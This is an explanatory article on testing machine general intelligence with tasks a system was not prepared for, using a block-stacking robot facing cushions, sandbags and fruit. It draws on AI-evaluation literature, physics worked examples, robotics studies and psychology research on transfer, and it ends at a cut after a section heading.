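# Judging general intelligence by tasks a system was not prepared for: building with cushions or sandbags and packing fruit

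## What does it mean to judge intelligence by tasks a system was not prepared for?

General intelligence is the ability to do many kinds of task well, rather than just one. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it in machines. One proposal is to take a machine that does one task well and give it, without warning, a different task that nobody trained or programmed it to do.

A robot arm stacks wooden blocks, setting each one squarely on the last and rarely knocking the tower down. Its operators then replace the blocks with sofa cushions and ask for something as tall as the tower was. Or they give it sandbags and ask for a low wall, or give it a crate and some peaches and ask it to fill the crate without bruising the fruit. These jobs also involve picking things up and putting them down so that they stay put, but a robot that only repeats its block routine will probably do badly at them.

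The criterion is that a system skilled at one task shows a sign of general intelligence if it can also do a related task that neither its makers nor its training prepared it for. People disagree about how much such a sign would prove.

LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a page on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, illustrates this way of judging intelligence by comparing three builders. Bees are born able to make hives, and beavers have an instinct for building dams. Humans have no inborn routine for either job but can learn both, and can look at a hive and a dam and picture an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. A bee may well make a better hive than any human could, but its inborn skill does not extend to dams.

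### Terms

The *base task* is the one the system has already shown it can do, here stacking rigid blocks. A single successful tower is not enough to show this, because it may have stood by chance. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises Harding and Sharadin's 2024 account of capability, under which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", given appropriate conditions.

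A *task family* is a set of tasks that share a kind of goal and material. For example, all tasks that involve building structures from sandbags form one family, including building a straight wall or a ring around a drain. An *adjacent task* comes from another family but shares part of the base task's structure, and the system cannot do it by repeating the same routine. Replacing blue blocks with red ones would not create an adjacent task. Similarly, an example on LessWrong notes that a person who has learned to drive blue cars needs no separate practice for red ones, since the mental work is almost identical.

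A system is *unprepared* for a family of tasks if neither it nor its developers have done any training, tuning, programming or rehearsal aimed at that family. It may still have a good deal of general knowledge. For example, a robot whose vision software learned from thousands of photographs of peaches is still unprepared for packing them if none of that training was aimed at packing fruit.

*Transfer* is the effect that learning one task has on how well a system performs another task, or how quickly it learns that task. Showing transfer requires a comparison. If a robot lays sandbags well after practicing with blocks, the practice may not have helped, because a robot that had never stacked a block might lay sandbags just as well.

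In a *zero-shot* attempt, the system sees no demonstration of the new task, and in a *one-shot* attempt it sees one. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task. A robot fine-tuned on even a small set of sandbag data is no longer unprepared for sandbags. A single demonstration during the test is less of a problem because it is one of the stated test conditions, so readers can take it into account when they judge the result.

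### Two definitions of artificial intelligence

Under one long-standing view of AI, the block stacker might not need to do anything more. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by [humans]", as Hernández-Orallo quotes him in *AI Evaluation* (2014). On this view, the field progresses as machines perform more tasks. If the next task is to build a sandbag wall, engineers may build a robot specifically for that.

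John McCarthy, another founder, emphasized machines when he defined the field as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He had called for generality long before. In the draft of his 1971 lecture *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he acknowledged that work on particular activities such as chess and theorem proving had been worthwhile, but called for attention to a general artificial intelligence that could take on any problem a human can.

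The Valencia computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo later gave the wording closest to the criterion. To avoid the word "intelligence", he described AI as the effort to build machines that can carry out "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, called this a paraphrase of McCarthy in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). But Hernández-Orallo presented it as a step beyond McCarthy's definition, which does not mention preparation.

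The new wording was prompted by the fact that machines had come to outdo people at one task after another, from calculation in the nineteenth century to chess in the 1990s, yet, as Hernández-Orallo pointed out, no single system could do all of these tasks or learn to. The nearest substitute was what he calls the big-switch approach, in which a robot detects whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program. A block stacker that switched between separate programs for cushions, sandbags and fruit would satisfy Minsky but not Hernández-Orallo, because its programmers would have prepared it for each of those jobs.

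Each definition therefore needs its own kind of test. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, separates task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the job its designers built it for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to characterise the system by what it can do more generally. An ability here is a property that lets a system perform well over a range of tasks. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks that require it. *Just aware enough* uses this distinction to discuss how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems.

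McCarthy's own work on blocks gives a good idea of how preparation hides inside a program. McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out logical axioms for a machine that moves and paints blocks. In his notation *s* is a situation, and result(*e*, *s*) is the situation that follows when event *e* happens in *s*. One axiom covers the block that moves: if its top is clear, its destination is clear and it is not too heavy, it ends up at the destination. Another covers everything else. For any block *y* other than the block *x* that the machine moves to a place *l*,

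loc(*y*, result(move(*x*, *l*), *s*)) = loc(*y*, *s*).

In words, moving one block leaves all the others where they were. This is true of blocks if the machine is careful, but not of a pile of cushions, where each new cushion squashes the ones underneath. A programmer who wrote that line had prepared the machine only for rigid objects, perhaps without thinking about it.

McCarthy knew this problem well. He complained that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with the data structures. He also complained that whenever he and his colleagues settled on some axioms, they could think of situations where the axioms did not apply. His later versions of the axioms allowed for exceptions, but somebody still had to think of the exceptions and write them in.

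In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), a workshop group including Adams, Arel and Bach listed requirements for a general system. The first is that new tasks do not require anyone to reprogram it. The group's counterexample was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Moving Watson's technology into healthcare would have taken substantial reprogramming, which the group likened to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

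### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's 2019 paper contains the most developed argument that superb performance on a hard task is not proof of intelligence. He argues that skill at a task also depends heavily on the knowledge developers build into the system and the amount of training data they give it. With an unlimited supply of either, they can give the system as much skill as they like, and its score will be a poor guide to how it would cope with anything else.

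Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is his example of built-in knowledge. Psychologists had expected a chess machine to need planning, learning and several other general abilities, because people use them to play chess. Engineers reached the same level without those general abilities, using a method that was useful only for similar board games.

He illustrates the role of data with a thought experiment about a lookup table that stores situations, each with a good action. Given a new situation, the table finds the nearest stored one and returns its action. With enough entries, it can master any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, including any video game. But how far it can generalize from a stored case to a new one depends only on its rule for measuring nearness, which extra entries don't change. A stacking robot of this kind, faced with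 a cushion, would look up the most similar block and handle the cushion the same way.

Real systems had shown a similar pattern. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play, beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people well below champion level had found reliable ways to win.

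According to Chollet, chess impresses us in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play. A strong human player must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn, so the skill is good evidence of that capacity. If a machine acquired its skill in some other way, the skill is not good evidence of it. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

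Chollet acknowledges some of the argument's limits. Task performance is the right measure when the task is all one wants; a factory that needs only stacked blocks does not need a system that can also build with cushions. He argues that high skill leaves open whether a system that learned from huge amounts of data is intelligent; he does not claim that such a system must lack intelligence. He also thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 generalised only weakly, but his argument about evidence does not depend on that claim.

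Preparation matters because it can explain a robot's success. If the robot's makers have already simulated ten million sandbag walls, an observer can attribute a good wall to those simulations, but otherwise the observer has to look for another explanation.

### New to whom?

A task can be new to a robot but familiar to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer hears that the test will involve cushions and adds a rule telling the robot to press down on the pile before placing the next item. Even if the robot has never touched a cushion, it may build a respectable pile by relying on the engineer's foresight rather than its own.

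Chollet defines *system-centric generalization* as the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not itself encountered. He defines *developer-aware generalization* as the ability of any system, whether it learns or not, to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. The cushion-pressing robot shows some system-centric generalization but no developer-aware generalization. The definition of "unprepared" above uses the stricter, developer-aware sense.

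In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, where people average about 100. According to Hernández-Orallo, who recounts the episode, the program was another big switch, with routines for kinds of question that Sanghi and Dowe had already seen. They said themselves that it was not intelligent. The psychologist Douglas Detterman later proposed an IQ challenge for Watson with two levels. The programmers could see the types of test beforehand at the lower level, but not at the higher one. He wrote that only a computer that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

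### Grades of generalization

Novelty also comes in degrees. Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones, and he ranks systems by how much difference they can handle. The lowest-ranked systems do not generalize at all. One example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible continuation, so that no position in the game is new to it. A robot that repeats fixed movements over blocks in fixed positions is similar.

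*Local generalization*, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases of a known task after training on many similar cases. Chollet's example is an image classifier that learns from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones. The block stacker generalizes locally when it handles a starting position that was not in its training.

*Broad generalization*, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet mentions Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In 2019, Chollet judged that arguably no AI system had reached this level of generalization.

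*Extreme generalization* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. For the block stacker, one such task might be drawing up a school timetable in which later lessons depend on earlier ones. Humans, and possibly some other species, were the only examples he could give of systems with this ability.

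Building with cushions or sandbags and packing fruit belong with broad generalization, because they are all handling tasks and their similarities to block tasks are fairly concrete. Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalization, so a robot that succeeded at these tasks would be one grade below it on his scale. He also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and offers a formula for how much generalization a task demands. Even people look specialised on this account. They are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

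The grades are easy to confuse with breadth, the number of different things a system can do. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, compares two agents on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the even performer looks more general. He then defines generality by whether an agent succeeds across tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Such scores are useful, but they don't show how the agent came to do well, and it could have practised all five tasks. Chollet makes the same complaint about benchmarks that combine many tasks developers know in advance. They still measure skill, however many tasks are added. A robot that trains for a season each on cushions, sandbags and fruit becomes more useful, but a tester applying the criterion would then have to use a different task.

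## What changes when blocks give way to cushions, sandbags or fruit?

A robot that stacks wooden blocks can plan a whole tower before it touches the first block, because blocks keep their shape and stay where the robot puts them. Cushions sink under one another's weight, sandbags mould themselves to whatever they land on, and fruit rolls and bruises. The goal also changes with sandbags and fruit, since a sandbag wall has to hold back water and a fruit crate has to be filled.

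### What a block stacker can rely on

The main rule for rigid blocks concerns the centre of mass, the point at which an object's weight effectively acts. A block stays on another if its centre of mass lies over the area where the two touch. For a taller stack, Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, describe a check that runs from top to bottom. It treats the top block as one body, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. At every joint, the centre of mass of everything above must lie over the contact area. If the blocks above a joint have masses *m*₁, *m*₂, … and horizontal positions *x*₁, *x*₂, …, their combined centre of mass is at

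(*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂ + …) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …).

Suppose a robot stacks equal 10 cm cubes so that each one sits 3 cm further to the right than the one below. The centres of the second and third cubes are then 3 cm and 6 cm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, an average of 4.5 cm. The bottom cube extends 5 cm to the right of its centre, so the stack stands. A fourth cube, at 9 cm, moves the average to 6 cm, and the upper three cubes tip over the edge of the bottom one. A robot that checked only whether each new cube would balance on the one beneath it would not predict this collapse.

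The rule holds for rigid, convex objects in a single column on flat ground. It sets no limit on the height of a perfectly centred tower. Curved surfaces make a column hard to balance, because a ball touches the object below it at little more than a point.

Groth and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from pictures which simulated stacks would fall. They were surprised by how well a network trained only on cubes handled stacks with other shapes, and suggested that it had learned something like the centre-of-mass principle. Such knowledge could be useful well beyond cubes, but every object in their simulations was rigid.

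Even with rigid objects, a robot trained to stack can fail more often when the shapes are new. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, made 152 solid objects by stretching, slanting or adding sides to a cube, and had a robot arm place one on top of another. A controller trained in simulation on the same five combinations of objects used in the real-robot test succeeded in 67.9% of attempts, compared with 51.9% for one trained on other shapes.

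Success rates varied widely between combinations of objects, which the averages don't show. When both objects were box-shaped, the controller that had never practised on them succeeded 91.1% of the time, slightly more often than the one that had. In another combination, where the top object had slanted sides that were hard to grip and the bottom one rolled easily, the unpractised controller succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 72.8% for the other. Its skill carried over badly when the shapes required a technique beyond picking an object up and setting it down.

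### Cushions

Cushions are elastic, so the height of a stack depends on the load. Suppose we stack five cushions, each 15 cm thick, with a mass of 0.5 kg and a stiffness of 250 newtons per metre (N/m), so a force of 2.5 newtons squashes a cushion by 1 cm. If they were rigid, the stack would be 75 cm tall.

Each cushion weighs about 4.9 newtons, enough to squash any cushion underneath it by 1.96 cm. The bottom cushion carries four others, the next carries three, then two, then one, and the top cushion carries none. The total loss of height is therefore

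(4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) × 1.96 cm ≈ 19.6 cm,

and the stack is about 55 cm tall. More generally, *n* cushions of thickness *L*, mass *m* and stiffness *k* reach a height of

*H*(*n*) = *nL* − (*mg*/*k*) × *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The second cushion adds 13.0 cm, the third 11.1 cm, the fourth 9.1 cm and the fifth only 7.2 cm. According to the formula, a ninth cushion would make the stack shorter.

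The formula is too simple for a stack that tall. Under it, a cushion compresses by the same amount for each extra newton, but real foam stiffens as its pores close. The bottom cushion in the five-cushion stack is calculated to lose more than half its thickness, so a real one would probably sink somewhat less. The formula also leaves out each cushion's compression under its own weight, which would take off about another centimetre per cushion unless the 15 cm was measured with the cushion lying flat and so already includes it.

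After placing four cushions, a block-stacking robot would calculate the top of the stack to be at 60 cm, when it is really at about 48 cm. If it let go at the planned height, the fifth cushion would drop 12 cm and might land crooked. Its weight would then compress the four cushions below by almost 8 cm in total. The robot needs to measure the height of the stack again before each placement, or lower each cushion until it meets resistance.

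Stacking order also starts to matter. Rigid blocks make a tower of the same height in any order. But suppose one of the five cushions has a mass of 1.5 kg. At the bottom, it causes no extra loss of height because there is nothing under it to squash. At the top, it squashes each of the four cushions below by an extra 3.9 cm, making the stack nearly 16 cm shorter.

Tilting is harder to deal with. A cushion that lands off centre squashes one side of the pile more than the other. The top then slopes, which shifts the load further towards the low side. Engineers call this leaning instability, and the Leaning Tower of Pisa is the most famous example. Ingenia's *The stabilisation of the Leaning Tower of Pisa* compares it to a tower of model bricks on a soft carpet, which can't be built beyond a critical height, however careful the builder is. In Science in School's *Propping up the wall*, the engineer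 John Burland likens the ground at Pisa to foam rubber and explains that the critical height depends on a building's weight and diameter.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Let a rigid load of weight *W* stand on a cushion of width *b* and stiffness *k*, with the load's centre of mass at a height *h* above the cushion. If the load tilts by a small angle *θ*, its weight tends to turn it further, with a moment (turning effect) of *Whθ*. The cushion pushes back harder on the squashed side, which gives a righting moment of *kb*²*θ*/12. The load stays upright only if

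*Wh* < *kb*²/12.

A 2 kg load on a cushion 50 cm wide with the stiffness given above is stable only if its centre of mass is less than about 27 cm above the cushion. The top four cushions in the example together weigh 2 kg, and their centre of mass is about 22 cm above the bottom cushion. If they were rigid, they would be within the limit by about 5 cm. Since each of them can tilt too, the real limit is lower, and the fifth cushion may well bring the pile down even if the robot centres it perfectly.

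Foam also responds slowly. It can keep sinking for some time after a weight is placed on it, and it takes time to rise once the weight is removed. A stack that looks level when the robot lets go may be leaning a minute later. If the robot removes a badly placed cushion and immediately measures the height of the one underneath, the measurement may soon be wrong because the foam is still rising.

People who build cushion forts usually avoid these problems by leaning cushions against a sofa or against each other, which works well if the floor is rough enough. A stiff cushion leaning against a smooth wall at an angle *α* to the floor needs friction from the floor equal to its weight divided by 2 tan *α*. That is 29% of its weight at 60 degrees and half its weight at 45 degrees. A robot that has always put flat faces on flat faces has had no reason to learn about sideways support. It might have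 to discover that the best way to build something tall from cushions is to stand them on edge and brace them.

### Sandbags

Sandbags are soft too, but sand does not spring back. When a builder presses a half-empty sandbag into place, the bag spreads into the gaps around it and stays there, leaving a fairly flat surface for the next one. The stack doesn't keep sinking the way a stack of cushions does, but the builder has to shape every bag.

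Sandbags seal better when they are only partly filled. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Flood Fighting* (2018) recommends filling bags to between a third and a half of their capacity, which keeps them light and lets them form a good seal. The Corps's *Flood Fight Handbook* (2016) recommends filling them about half full, to a weight of 35 to 40 pounds (16 to 18 kg), although its shovelling instructions allow up to two-thirds. An overfilled bag stays round and leaves gaps that water can get through. A robot used to blocks would choose badly if it picked the bags most like blocks, because those are the full, firm ones.

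To build a sandbag wall, the builder clears the ground of debris, lays each bag lengthwise, parallel to the flow of the water, and folds the empty end under the filled part. The next bag overlaps it. The builder offsets each new layer, or course, by half a bag so that the joints don't line up, and stamps every bag down. Walking on a bag closes voids and flattens the top, which stops the next layer from slipping, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sandbag information*. Above three courses, an unsupported wall needs a pyramid shape, in which courses of lengthwise bags alternate with courses of crosswise ones.

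The Corps recommends a base three times as wide as the wall is high. NDSU (2023), guidance from North Dakota State University, gives the example of a 4-foot dike with a 12-foot base. It also advises building at least a foot above the predicted flood crest and, for a dike more than about 3 feet high, digging a shallow trench under it so that the bags grip the ground. The Corps prefers to keep sandbag levees to 3 feet (0.9 m) and regards 5 feet (1.5 m) as the practical limit.

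A broad base uses up bags quickly. The Corps's estimates for each foot of length are 6 bags for a levee 1 foot high, 21 for 2 feet, 45 for 3 feet, 78 for 4 feet and 120 for 5 feet. These numbers follow a pattern. A bag is about 4 inches high once it is in place, according to *Sandbagging for Flood Protection*, a guide from Brookings County in South Dakota, so each foot of height takes three courses. If each course is one bag wider than the course above it, a levee *H* feet high needs

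1 + 2 + … + 3*H* = 3*H*(3*H* + 1)/2

bags per foot of length, which reproduces all five estimates. Doubling the height of a block tower doubles the number of blocks, but going from a 1-foot levee to a 2-foot one takes three and a half times as many bags. A 3-foot levee 500 feet long would take 22,500 of them, or 450 tons of sand.

The wall has a broad base to resist the push of the water. Water of depth *d* and density *ρ* pushes on each metre of the wall's length with a force of *ρgd*²/2, which acts at a height of *d*/3. At a depth of 0.9 m, the force is about 4,000 newtons, and its turning moment about the foot of the wall is about 1,200 newton-metres (N·m).

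Suppose a robot builds a sandbag wall 0.9 m high and one bag's length thick, about 36 cm. If sand has a density of 1,600 kg per cubic metre, each metre of the wall weighs about 5,100 newtons, and that weight resists tipping with a moment of about 920 N·m. The wall satisfies the centre-of-mass rule at every joint and would stand on a dry day, but floodwater would push it over. A triangular levee of the same height with the recommended base weighs about 19,000 newtons per metre and resists tipping with a moment of roughly 26,000 N·m. These figures assume that each structure moves as one piece and that no water gets underneath, so they overstate the stability of both designs.

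Water can also go through or under a wall. The Corps warns that even a well-built sandbag barrier may not be watertight, and suggests sealing a levee with plastic sheeting. The sheeting should lie loosely, because water will press it against the bags and could puncture it if it were tight. Sheets should go on from downstream to upstream, each overlapping the last by at least 3 feet, so the current can't get under the edge and tear them off.

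Some of the guidance is to let water through, even though the goal is to stop it. Water that seeps under a levee can bubble up on the dry side, forming a boil. If the water is clear, the Corps advises leaving the boil alone and checking it regularly. If the water is dirty, it is carrying soil away from under the levee, and the builder should ring the boil with sandbags, just high enough to slow the flow until the water clears. Blocking the boil completely would leave the pressure in place, and another would form elsewhere. A robot could hardly work this out from building towers, though it might if it understood how water moves through soil.

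### Robots that build with bags

Roboticists have been interested in soft building materials partly because they make some kinds of building easier. In *Materials and mechanisms for amorphous robotic construction*, Napp, Rappoli and colleagues (2012) compared three materials without a fixed shape and noted that such materials conform to the surface beneath them, which lets robots build reliably on rough ground. In *Distributed Amorphous Ramp Construction in Unstructured Environments*, Napp and Nagpal gave a procedure for one or more robots to build ramps by adding such material a little at a time.

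Soleymani, Trianni and colleagues (2015), in *Bio-inspired construction with mobile robots and compliant pockets*, used a robot to build a barrier from plastic bags of rice, each 12 cm long and weighing about 100 g. To place a rigid part, a robot generally has to choose three coordinates for position and three for orientation. This robot chose only the two coordinates for the spot on the ground, because a bag's orientation didn't matter and the pile determined its height. It then switched off its magnet and let the bag fall.

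The robot had no plan of the finished structure and chose where to leave each bag using two rules that involved chance. As it drove along the barrier, it was less likely to stop where it could see many bags nearby, so it tended to fill in the thin parts. The probability of stopping was proportional to 1/(1 + *α*²*N*²), where *N* is the number of bags nearby and *α* is a constant. Once it turned towards the barrier, it was more likely to release its bag where the others were concentrated, which kept the barrier compact.

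In 20 trials of 30 bags each, the robot took about 83 seconds per bag. The largest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring bags was typically about 10.5 cm, less than the length of a bag. The researchers judged the barriers by evenness, compactness, gaps and speed. They did not pour water against the barriers, so the experiment covers only laying the bags evenly and close together, which soft material makes easy.

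The robot also had a lot of help. Each bag had a metal strip for the magnet to grip and red tape for the camera to detect. Landmarks showed where the barrier should go. Whenever the robot took a bag, a person put another in the same place and lined it up. This was sensible engineering, but it means the robot was thoroughly prepared for bags.

Saboia da Silva, Thangavelu and Napp (2019) set a more demanding goal in *Autonomous Multi-Material Construction with a Heterogeneous Robot Team*. Their robots had to use bean bags and stiff foam blocks to build a ramp they could then drive up. The same type of robot handled both materials, using a gripper for the bags and a suction cup for the foam. An overhead depth camera measured the shape of the structure.

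The team expressed the goal as a condition on height rather than a blueprint. For any two points *p* and *q* less than one robot length apart, the heights *h* had to satisfy

|*h*(*p*) − *h*(*q*)| ≤ *ε* + *κ*|*p* − *q*|.

Here *κ* is the steepest slope the robot can climb (0.314, or about 17 degrees), and *ε* is the largest sudden step it can drive over. After every placement, the system measured the structure again and recalculated where it could add material. It put foam blocks in the big spaces, large bags in the gaps between the blocks, and small bags wherever the surface was still too rough to drive on.

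Seven of the eight runs produced a ramp that the robots could climb, in 58 to 148 minutes. The run that failed used the most foam, 14 blocks. Ramps made only of foam fell apart as soon as a robot drove on them, because the blocks weighed about 20 g each and slid or flipped. Ramps made only of bags spread out at first, so the robots had to add more bags, but the finished ramps were dense enough to hold.

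This is good evidence that a robot can cope with soft material without an exact model of how it deforms. The system used a rough upper limit on how much each small bag could raise the surface, then checked the result, without calculating whether anything would be stable. A block stacker that already measured its tower after every placement would have an advantage with bags, and probably with cushions, over one that followed a fixed plan and would have to learn to check the results.

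### Fruit

The goal in packing fruit is to fit as many pieces as possible into a fixed space without damaging them, whereas the goal in stacking is to build as high as possible with the objects available.

Consider oranges 7.5 cm across and a 24-litre crate. Treated as a sphere, each orange has a volume of about 221 cubic centimetres. Spheres can't fill a space completely, and the fraction they do fill is called the packing fraction. Equal spheres that someone pours in and shakes down settle at about 0.64. The densest possible arrangement, the one greengrocers use for pyramids of oranges, reaches about 0.74. The corresponding numbers of oranges are

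0.64 × 24,000 / 221 ≈ 69 and 0.74 × 24,000 / 221 ≈ 80.

Both figures ignore the walls, which matter a great deal in a crate only a few oranges wide. In a crate measuring 40 by 30 by 20 cm, a block stacker would probably put the oranges in straight rows and columns, five by four, with room for two layers. That makes 40 oranges, and the sides of the crate would keep the columns from collapsing.

Nesting the oranges fits many more in the crate than stacking them in straight columns. If rows of four and three alternate along the crate, 21 oranges fit in the bottom layer. The second layer sits in the hollows of the first and holds 17, and the third holds another 21. Because nested layers are only 6.1 cm apart, three of them reach 19.7 cm and just fit under the rim, for a total of 59 oranges. Real oranges vary in size, so a packer could not follow this plan exactly, but even a somewhat untidy nested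 arrangement would hold more than straight columns.

Some knowledge of blocks remains useful. An orange resting in the hollow between three others stays put because its centre of mass lies over the triangle formed by the points of contact. A robot that had learned this general principle from blocks could apply it to oranges, but having learned to look for a flat face wouldn't help, because oranges have none.

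Unequal sizes complicate the geometry, but they also let small fruit fill the gaps between larger ones. In the densest arrangement of equal spheres, the largest holes have room for a sphere 0.414 times as wide, or 3.1 cm for these oranges. Filling every such hole with a small plum would raise the packing fraction from 0.74 to about 0.79. The packer would have to add the plums before closing the layer above, and a plum that was slightly too large would hold the oranges apart and waste more space than it filled.

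Fruit in a crate can also bruise, either from the steady weight of the fruit above or from the brief impact when something lands. If each fruit in the three-layer crate weighs 200 g, the 38 in the upper layers press on the 21 at the bottom with an average of about 3.5 newtons each. One of these fruits experiences an average force of about 100 newtons if it drops 10 cm and stops within 2 mm. The robot that misjudged the height and dropped a cushion 12 cm did no harm, but dropping a peach that far would probably spoil it.

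A programmer could not give the robot one safe force for all fruit, because the limit depends on the kind of fruit, its ripeness, and the area over which the force is applied. A firm peach may survive a squeeze that ruins a ripe one of the same size and nearly the same colour. These differences also affect the packing order, since hard, heavy fruit should go at the bottom and ripe fruit on top.

Bruises also tend to show late. When a misplaced block makes a tower fall, the robot can detect the mistake at once. A bruise may take hours to turn brown, and by then the robot could have handled fifty more peaches the same way. To be careful before it has seen any failures, it needs some prior idea that fruit is easy to damage. Pressing down, which improves a sandbag wall, would fit a few more peaches into the crate but crush them.

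Researchers have developed robots specifically for packing. *Stow* (2025) describes a robotic system that packs items into fabric pods, and it cites earlier projects, including one on densely packing irregular, unfamiliar objects and another on packing deformable packages with a two-armed robot. A fruit packer needs both abilities. It must also judge how hard it can press, and deformable parcels are a poor guide to that because they can often take a dent that would ruin a peach.

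### What carries over

The three jobs differ in which habits from block stacking cause trouble and in what the robot has to find out for itself.

| New task | What carries over from blocks | What the robot must unlearn | What it must discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with cushions | Gripping and placing; keeping the load centred | Each item adds its full thickness; lower items stay still; order does not affect height | How far cushions sink and how slowly they recover; when a stack starts to lean; how to brace it |
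| Building a sandbag wall | Working in courses; supporting each item from below | A full, firm unit is best; a narrow wall is good enough if it stands | How to fill and shape a bag; how wide to make the base; where water gets through or under |
| Packing a crate of fruit | Planning positions and order; balancing each item on its supports | Items need flat faces and straight columns; a small drop is harmless | How round items nest; how much force each fruit can take; which fruit is ripe |

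## Do people and animals carry a skill over to a new task?

Testing a block-stacking robot with cushions, sandbags and fruit seems reasonable partly because we assume a person who was good with blocks would cope with them too. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people carry what they learn in one task over to another, and have found that people do this less well than one might expect.

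### The case that transfer is rare

At the start of the twentieth century, many educators believed that studying a hard subject such as Latin improved learning and attention in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged this belief in 1901, as Bransford and Schwartz recount in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). They had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, with feedback, and then asked them to judge the areas of circles and triangles. The practice did little to improve their judgments of the new shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there is no general skill of estimating area, and that people mostly learn particular reactions to particular situations.

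Douglas Detterman, the psychologist who proposed the IQ challenge for Watson, argued in *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993) that most studies fail to find transfer of a skill to a new task, and that the rest find it only by using very generous criteria. He thought transfer was rare and that its likelihood depended directly on how similar the two situations were. The blog post *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth* quotes his advice to teachers: "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them". If he is right, a block-stacking system that fails with sandbags is doing no worse than most people would.

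Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which someone repeats a behaviour in a new situation. This fits the tasks here poorly, because an adjacent task is by definition one that the system can't do by repeating its routine. A block builder who gives a sandbag wall a broad base has done something new, even if the idea came from knowing why towers fall. But a looser definition doesn't account for every failure to transfer, because in some well-known experiments people only had to carry over an idea, and most still didn't.

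### The general and the tumour

The experiments use a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave the puzzle to 50 students without help, and only four found this solution.

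Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to the fortress, but small groups can pass safely. The general divides his army, sends a group down each road, and has them all arrive at once. Of 47 students who read the story and knew that it might contain hints, 76% found the matching solution to the tumour puzzle.

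Gick and Holyoak then hid the connection by presenting the story as part of a memory experiment. Students studied and wrote down the story and two irrelevant ones, then tried the tumour puzzle after a short break. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 did. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so probably only one student had noticed the connection unaided. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without the hint had the knowledge they needed, but most did not realise that it applied.

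People did somewhat better without irrelevant stories to distract them. In that version, 7 of 17 students solved the puzzle unaided after reading and recalling the general's story. Another six solved it once the researchers told them to use the story, and four never did. Across these experiments and a 1983 follow-up, Pedone (2001) reports that about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% solved it unaided after a story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made a significant difference.

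Gick and Holyoak tested whether people carry over a solution they have worked out themselves, which is closer to a robot's situation after practising with blocks. They asked 45 students to solve the general's problem before the doctor's. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, nine (41%) went on to divide the rays, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the first problem. Among students who had read a ready-made solution, 76% did so.

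Earlier experience can also mislead people. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of the other students, even though the puzzle rules out an operation. Psychologists call this negative transfer, which the National Academies describe as earlier experience hurting performance on a related task. A robot that picks the fullest, firmest sandbags because they are most like blocks would make the same kind of mistake.

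We can't predict from these results how people would build with cushions. Medicine and warfare have little in common on the surface, while a cushion is obviously something one can stack. The students also worked on paper, so they couldn't try an idea and watch it fail. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single puzzle and a few stories. Christensen and Schunn (2005) later found that people did pick up useful analogies without being told to look for them, when they came across a relevant clue after failing to solve a problem. In a similar test, Gick and Holyoak had let 20 students work on the tumour puzzle before reading the story, and found no benefit. So people sometimes notice a connection on their own, but a tester can't assume they will.

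The experiments suggest being careful with instructions, even one as simple as telling a robot to "use what you know about stacking blocks". In the tumour experiments, nearly everyone succeeded when given a single sentence of that sort, while most people failed without it.

### Testing how fast people learn

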